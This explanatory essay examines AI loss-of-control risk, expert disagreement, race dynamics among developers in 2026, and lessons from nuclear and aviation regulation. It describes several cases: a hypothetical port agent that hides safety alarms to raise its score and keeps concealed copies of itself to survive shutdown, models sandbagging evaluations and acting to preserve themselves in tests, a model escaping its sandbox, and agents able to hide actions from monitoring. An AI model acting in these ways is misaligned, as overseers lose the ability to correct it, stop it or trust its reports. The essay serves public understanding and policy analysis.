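# Do governments and the public understand AI risk well enough to prevent a catastrophic loss of control?

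## What loss of control means and what counts as understanding it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, answer expert-level questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers warn that people could lose control of such systems, with catastrophic results. Some also argue that serious accidents become likely over time unless governments step in and the public understands the danger. Other researchers think the danger is remote or the warning is confused. To judge whether governments and the public understand AI risk well enough to prevent a catastrophe, it helps to know first what loss of control means and how strong the case for expecting it looks.

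The second *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the science written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction.

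The clause about regaining control distinguishes loss of control from ordinary malfunction and misuse. An AI system that invents a court precedent has malfunctioned, but a lawyer can catch the error and stop using the system. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, such as through a scam or a cyberattack. After a loss of control, nobody controls the system, and nobody can stop it without unacceptable harm. These categories overlap somewhat. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as an extreme kind of malfunction, and they point out that somebody could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

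Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and about AI agents in particular. AI agents use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may cause harm before anyone can intervene.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many extinction scenarios assume it, but the definition of loss of control does not require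 it.

### How control could slip away

For a loss of control to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A hypothetical example shows how these three conditions might occur together without anyone deciding to give up control.

A port authority puts an AI agent in charge of container traffic and scores it on delays. At first a dispatcher approves every decision. The results are good, so after some months she approves decisions in daily batches, and the authority lets the agent rent cloud servers. Safety alarms cause delays, so the agent starts relabelling them as routine notices, which raises its score. An outage would also cause delays, so it keeps spare copies of itself running on servers that aren't listed in any inventory. Neighbouring ports are impressed and hand over their own schedules.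 When an inspector notices the missing alarms and orders a shutdown, the copies keep running, and the dispatchers who could run the port by hand have retired. It is hard to say on which day people lost control, but regaining it would now mean closing a whole coast's ports for weeks.

Part of this story is what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The relabelled alarms and hidden copies are active loss of control, which is the focus of most research. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. That judgement predates the incidents of 2026,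 in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

### How far experts disagree, and about what

Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from near zero to near certainty. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

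Bengio and colleagues say the disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The other evidence supports this fairly well.

On capabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the most telling numbers. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10%. So a good part of what looks like disagreement about danger may be disagreement about speed. (The question covers catastrophes of every kind that AI might cause, so loss of control accounts for only some of the total. The figures are also totals up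 to a date. A hazard rate, which matters for the argument about accidents, is the chance that an accident of a given severity happens in one period, given that none has happened before.)

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Just over half agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. About a third agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

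Deployment depends partly on how society reacts. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts governments and the public to a greater danger is often called a warning shot. Whether warning shots do lead to protective rules is an open empirical question.

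### The sceptics

Some sceptics accept that AI could escape human control but think the danger is distant. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that systems capable of threatening humanity are a long way off and that policymakers should spend their limited resources on more urgent harms. It still treats misalignment as a real problem and calls it "extremely risky" to build superintelligent systems before researchers make progress on it. Brookings discloses that Meta, an AI developer, is among its donors. The commentary cited signs that progress had stalled, but seven months later Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They also reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person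 half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

A larger group of researchers worries about other things. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. They also criticise surveys that ask for a probability of extinction, because such questions treat researchers as oracles and hide their uncertainty. The criticism is reasonable, but their own question doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation. The two kinds of survey therefore measure different things and do not contradict each other. The answers are also more than two years old.

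In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate is badly framed, and observe that people who write at length about losing control rarely say what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, one group can lose it while another keeps it, and people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. AI far below superintelligence can therefore cause people to lose some control, and Chin and colleagues say that the potential for this has existed for a long time. The definition is a useful corrective to films about robot uprisings, but because it includes ordinary disruption, it is too broad to pick out the catastrophes that people want governments to prevent. Whether anyone can regain control is a better test for that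 purpose.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, with that of an opponent who regards arguments for existential risk as untestable speculation. It traces their different forecasts to two underlying disputes, over whether the arguments have testable content and whether the story of an AI's escape is coherent. More data about AI models would not by itself settle these disputes.

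Field's survey offers some evidence, though it is limited, that sceptics of AI risk are merely uninformed. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that almost any goal gives an advanced system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. However, only about 10% of the people Field invited replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, with which he is affiliated. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read the literature that uses these terms, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

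### Where the evidence stands

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to weigh the experiments as evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that would help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible".

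That phrase grades the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it is not an estimate of probability. They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. For self-copying, the studies conflicted. For situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, the evidence leaned against it. The common weakness was a lack of realism. In one study, researchers put 16 models into staged crises in which a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal. Models did act to preserve themselves, but they may have been doing little more than solving the puzzle they were given.

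All three scorers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both facts would tend to make the evidence look stronger, yet the scorers still judged it weak. Their verdict may also be too low, because the studies cover models only up to mid-2025 and no responsible researcher can run a fully realistic test of whether a dangerous system would escape. On a fair reading, the experiments give real grounds for concern but do not come close to settling the matter.

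An official may therefore know the subject well and still doubt that AI will escape human control, or be alarmed without knowing much about it.

### Concern, knowledge and capacity

The question of whether officials "understand" AI risk therefore combines three things: concern, knowledge and capacity. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk. Knowledge is whether they can correctly explain how AI systems work and how people could lose control of them. Capacity is the legal powers, information, staff and plans a government could use to detect and stop a dangerous system. It belongs to the government, though an individual lawmaker may have part of it.

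A legislator can be concerned about AI without understanding it or being able to act on her concern. She might come away from a documentary frightened and give speeches about extinction, but still believe that engineers write an AI model's behaviour line by line. She might also sit on the fisheries committee, where she can do nothing about the risk.

Suppose instead that she had spent a sabbatical studying machine learning. She can explain misalignment to a colleague, has read the sceptics, and thinks the danger is decades away. She now has knowledge but little concern, and she has no power because she is still on the fisheries committee.

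Or suppose she had never thought about AI, but a reshuffle made her chair of the committee that oversees a well-staffed AI regulator with the power to order a model offline. She would have a share of real capacity but no idea when to use it. Of these cases, an opinion poll would detect only the one in which she is frightened, and a quiz would detect only the one in which she has studied AI.

To act well, people need to understand four practical points, but they do not need a view on the odds of extinction. Sceptics can accept these points as readily as pessimists can, and the points can be used to check what lawmakers and voters know.

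1. Developers do not fully understand or specify how their models behave. A model learns from data, and training adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its performance improves. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour results. An official who pictures a programmer's mistake will expect a quick repair, and there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

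2. Tests can miss dangerous behaviour. In some experiments models scored lower on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues are more doubtful, because a model may only be recognising published test questions from its training data. On either account, a clean result before release is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

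3. Somebody must be able to halt the system, and an official needs to know who. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can normally switch it off, and the question is who can order the developer to do so. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

4. Capabilities change fast. The length of task that agents can complete on their own doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, by the measurements that Bengio and colleagues cite. At that pace, a law that takes two years to pass would come into force among agents able to handle tasks roughly ten times as long as those its drafters had in mind.

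## The argument that accidents become likely without outside oversight

Whether officials and voters understand AI risk would matter little if developers could keep the risk low by themselves. People who want stronger regulation usually argue that developers can't. They put the case in different ways, but most versions need the following steps:

1. Every year carries some chance of a serious AI accident.
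2. Competing developers bear only part of the cost of an accident and gain from moving fast, so they take too few precautions.
3. Only governments can bind all the developers.
4. Governments act only when officials and voters grasp the danger.
5. Therefore, unless governments act and the public understands the danger, a serious accident becomes likely over time.

The words "over time" rest on arithmetic, which is the easiest part to check.

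### How a small yearly chance adds up

Let p be the yearly hazard rate for a serious accident. The chance of getting through a year safely is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident in that time is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2% a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty, and it passes 50% in the thirty-fifth year. Nobody has measured p for frontier AI, and the 2% is only an illustration. But any constant annual risk above zero makes an accident nearly certain over a long enough period.

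If the hazard starts at 2% and falls by a fifth each year, to 1.6% in the second year and so on, the yearly chances add up to no more than 10% (2% divided by 0.2). The total chance of an accident cannot exceed that sum. Its exact limit is about 9.6%, and nine-tenths of that risk falls in the first decade. If the hazard instead grows by a fifth each year, the total chance passes 50% in the twelfth year.

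| Yearly hazard, starting at 2% | Total chance after 10 years | Total chance after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth each year | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Stays level | 18% | 45% |
| Rises by a fifth each year | 42% | Practically certain |

The conclusion therefore depends much more on whether the hazard falls, stays level or rises than on whether it is above zero. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the assumption that it stays level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says it was always a mistake to think of building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the chance. That is a fair objection to the formula, but people's choices can also raise the hazard. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically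 faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this could outrun anyone's ability to control them. If he is right, the hazard is more likely to rise than to fall unless somebody intervenes.

The formula also overstates the danger when nobody knows p. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 4% or, if the sceptics are right, zero. Using the average of 2% in the formula gives a 45% chance of an accident within thirty years, but the actual chance is 35%. Thirty years without an accident would also reduce the probability that the danger was ever real from 50% to less than 25%.

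Some safety engineers doubt that a yearly probability is the right tool. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) cite researchers who argue that classic probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI. Those methods suit machines that do not learn and whose parts break in known ways. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what the argument depends on than for forecasting.

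To keep the cumulative risk of an accident low permanently, oversight would have to ensure that precautions keep improving faster than the danger grows. A rule that cuts a constant annual risk once, from 2% to 1%, only delays the point at which the cumulative risk reaches 50% from the thirty-fifth year to the sixty-ninth.

### From an accident to a catastrophe

A catastrophe can be unlikely even when a serious accident is almost certain. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious accident every year, and that one serious accident in a hundred becomes a catastrophe. Over thirty years, at least one serious accident is almost certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is only about 6%. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of an accident requires knowing what share of accidents become catastrophes, and nobody knows that share for AI.

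This share might be small, because most accidents leave time to switch something off, and an early one may prompt better precautions. But it may grow as systems become more capable. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, and he does not derive it from a model, but he is right that the harm from a mistake depends on what the system is able to do when somebody makes it.

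Learning from accidents also works only if early accidents resemble later ones and people can still fix what went wrong. After a loss of control, they might not be able to.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that accidents are unavoidable. He argued that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them, because they are complex and tightly coupled. Their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and a fault spreads before operators can step in. Sooner or later several small faults combine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one adds more interactions.

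Perrow's theory fits AI development rather well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that nuclear reactors still have accidents, even though engineers understand them far better than anyone understands how a large AI model works internally. It also describes a small accident at OpenAI. While tidying up some code, researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model to write helpful, uplifting replies. Training ran overnight, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. No harm came of it, but the same mistake could be harmful with a more capable system.

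An accident may not even require a mistake. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system of AIs can become hazardous even when each one operates exactly as its developers trained it to. Inspecting the AIs one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that an AI developer may spend too little on safety research, play down the concerns of its own staff, or present work that mainly makes models more capable as safety work. Some of these organisational problems have nothing to do with competition. They note that the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened to state projects that faced little pressure from rivals. An AI project without a competitor could therefore still have a disastrous accident.

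Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree with Perrow. Air traffic controllers and the crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear reactors manage complex, dangerous systems for long periods with very few disasters. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, people in such organisations assume that something is about to fail, report their own mistakes, study near misses and practise for surprises. If these habits explain the low number of disasters, accidents are not inevitable.

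Perrow gives a reason to expect that the hazard in the calculation above cannot be reduced to zero, whereas research on reliable organisations suggests that it can keep falling. Perrow's view seems to fit AI better for now. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats much the same operations thousands of times and can learn from small errors, while a frontier developer replaces its most dangerous equipment every few months. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the habits of reliable organisations but say that these will not be enough for AI. They put more weight on keeping an accident from growing into a catastrophe than on preventing every accident. The success of reliable organisations is also not clear evidence for leaving developers alone, since governments run or license most of the standard examples.

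### Why a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the claim that competition leads developers to skimp on safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

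A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the gain from winning is the difference, se. There is also a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

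se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), unless μ is at least as large as en, in which case the teams take full precautions and the chance is zero. With maximum enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance drops to zero.

Surprisingly, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

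These teams lose everything in a disaster and cannot pass any of the damage on to outsiders, yet they still take large risks. The second premise attributes carelessness both to bearing only part of the damage and to the gain from speed. In this model, the gain from speed is enough by itself to make teams careless.

The model is crude. In it, full precautions remove all danger and only the winner can cause a disaster. It also rates enmity between teams on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody can measure in practice, so its percentages mean nothing outside the model. But it still shows how sensible teams can end up in a position that none of them likes and none can improve by slowing down alone. Armstrong and colleagues add that the teams could escape through an agreement. We would therefore expect real developers to be reluctant to slow down alone but eager for a rule that slows everyone.

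### What developers did in 2026

Much of what happened in 2026 matches that expectation. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model contains almost the same rule. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a team with no lead takes no precautions.

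In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They said the world lacks the tools for a deliberate slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

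Some developers then slowed down on their own. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late November Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research the capabilities of the next one, and said it had reassigned more than 100 employees from capabilities work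 to alignment and security.

These pauses refute the claim that companies never give up speed for safety. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The year's events better support a more careful version of the premise, that voluntary restraint doesn't last long enough and is too easy to reverse.

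Both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the September pause ended on 1 October and that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The day before that announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

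Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes what the companies have done but says they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The companies may have made the promise in good faith and then found it hard to keep.

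Meanwhile, calls for a common slowdown increased. On 12 September Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

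Such statements are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because a company near the front of a race has something to gain if everybody slows down and keeps their places. They are better evidence about incentives. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is close to the situation in which the model's teams cut corners. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a possible basis for shared thresholds. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about how information affects a race, this could backfire without a binding limit, because rivals who can see exactly how close the race is have more reason to hurry.

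### Would liability and reputation be enough?

A company that harms people can face lawsuits, and one that looks reckless can lose customers and staff. Perhaps these pressures already make developers careful enough.

Liability works best for accidents that are fairly common and that a company can afford to pay for, and badly for rare and enormous ones. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion, or 2% of the harm. In the worst scenarios, there might be no court left to order payment. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls AI risk an economic externality, a harm that falls on everyone while the companies keep the profit. He adds that because the danger is so uncertain, developers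 can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time.

Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and thezvi, who criticizes him on much else, agrees. Neither offers data on how liability has changed AI developers' conduct. The case against relying on liability is theoretical, but it is simple and hard to refute.

Amodei has more faith in reputation. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it is an executive's account of his own company's influence. It can also work only for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company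 publishes risk reports, but not whether its agents can evade its monitoring.

Amodei admits that being ahead, which gives a company the most influence over the others, also speeds up the whole field. In thezvi's view, Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence, and the practices it leads them to are still inadequate. Amodei does not think reputation is enough. Diario TI reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public, and that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines.

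### How governments could make things worse

Governments can be competitors as well as the remedy the argument treats them as. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control if they automate their weapons, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may well accept the 10% risk, even though it could lead to human extinction. In the race model, rival governments like these are teams with very high enmity, and no higher authority can make them slow down.

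For the same reason, the third premise is too strong. A government can bind the developers in its own territory, but only an agreement between governments could bind all of them. Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That belief can lead to caution combined with diplomacy, which he recommends, or to a faster race. A government that fully understood the danger might still choose to race if it feared a rival more than an accident.

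Regulation may also serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's proposals, arguing that small firms cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large labs can. Diario TI reports that Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which answers part of the complaint. A start-up could still face these costs just as it begins to catch up with the leaders. The exemption also leaves a gap. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

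Concentrated power is a harder problem because reducing the danger of a race can make it worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer competitors usually means less pressure to take risks. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A single state-backed project might take more care than five rivals but also give its owners power that nobody could check. Bengio wants institutions that stop any person, company or government from abusing advanced AI, and he says they do not yet exist. An outside regulator that developers must obey, but that builds no AI itself, avoids the worst of this trade-off, though somebody would still need to oversee the regulator.

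The fourth premise, that governments act only when officials and voters grasp the danger, has some merit. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. Officials who wait until a danger is obvious may start too late. But officials can also act on specialists' advice without most voters following the details, and they can understand a warning and still decline to act. By the start of December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws, even though the heads of the leading companies had asked in plain language for rules. Sacks's objection was about who would bear the cost of those rules, so explaining how AI could escape control would not answer it.

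## What other dangerous technologies show about disasters, regulation and public knowledge

Governments have brought dangerous technologies under control before, including nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines and ozone-destroying chemicals. These four cases are a useful test of the claim that governments act only when officials and voters understand the danger. In each, it matters whether a disaster came before the government acted, what officials already knew, and whether the public understood how the harm came about or only demanded safety.

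These cases are famous partly because governments eventually acted. The picture would be gloomier if it included leaded petrol and asbestos, which governments tolerated for decades after the first warnings. The lesson also depends on which part of a technology's history people look at. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies, found that early comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often concerned the 1940s, when scientists first worried about the bomb. Recent ones more often concern the inspections and arms treaties that came later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the oil and tobacco industries, where companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do, but it does not claim that AI companies have the same motives.

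### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but control room instruments showed it as closed. The operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average radiation dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable health effects.

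The Three Mile Island accident did little physical harm but led to major changes in nuclear safety. The NRC tightened its rules on plant design and operator training, opened an operations centre staffed around the clock, and expanded its inspection programme so that at least two inspectors lived near each plant and worked only there. A presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that power companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes* reports that the accident also sped up an international programme of safety reviews and led France to improve its control rooms and hold regular emergency drills.

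INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and reports the results privately to the company that runs it. Companies put up with this because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Most American power companies also had local monopolies at the time, so a company lost little by telling the others about its mistakes. AI developers face the same risk of a public backlash against all of them, but they compete for the same customers.

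Specialists knew a good deal about reactor risk before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC published the world's first full-scale probabilistic assessment of it in 1975. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that other operators might do the same, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

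The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 has a similar history. The control rods were meant to shut the reactor down, but under some conditions inserting them briefly raised its power. Soviet specialists had seen this in tests at another plant in 1983, but nobody made sure that Chernobyl's operators understood it. About 30 people died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. The Soviet authorities then modified their other reactors of this type, and within five months of the accident governments had agreed a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents quickly.

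The effect of public fear is harder to judge. The NRC acknowledges that fear and distrust grew after Three Mile Island. Defenders of nuclear power argue that this fear made reactors needlessly expensive and kept countries burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. Others point out that orders for new American reactors had collapsed by the late 1970s, before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Italy is a clearer example of how public fear can make a government act while giving it little guidance on what to do. It closed its reactors after voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, though few of those voters could have explained how a reactor works.

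### Civil aviation

Aviation regulation also grew out of disasters, but it took many of them. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and killed 128 people, and the US government began to overhaul air traffic control. That work was still under way in December 1960, when two more airliners collided over New York. The second collision killed 134 people, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) page *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*.

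A later crash led to a more original reform. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the phrase "cleared for the approach", descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the United crew reported the error to their company. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misread the phrase. The official accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, rejected this because various organisations had seen the problem for several years.

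The FAA responded by paying NASA, the US space agency, to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they can admit mistakes to it. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

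In 1974 Congress also made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, "totally separate and independent" from the Department of Transportation, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The board had been part of the department, whose own rules or air traffic controllers might have contributed to an accident. It can only make recommendations, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 it has closed.

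Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated the risk of death on commercial flights worldwide. Fortune (2025) reports that the risk fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That makes flying about 39 times safer. MIT News' *Study* describes the improvement as a rough doubling of safety every decade.

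Aviation is strong evidence that a technology can become safe without broad public understanding, since hardly any passengers can explain how air traffic control works. Passengers could rely on specialists who had good information and some independence from the airlines. Failures were also easy to recognise. Anyone can tell that a plane has crashed, but an AI agent that has escaped its monitoring may look like one that is working well.

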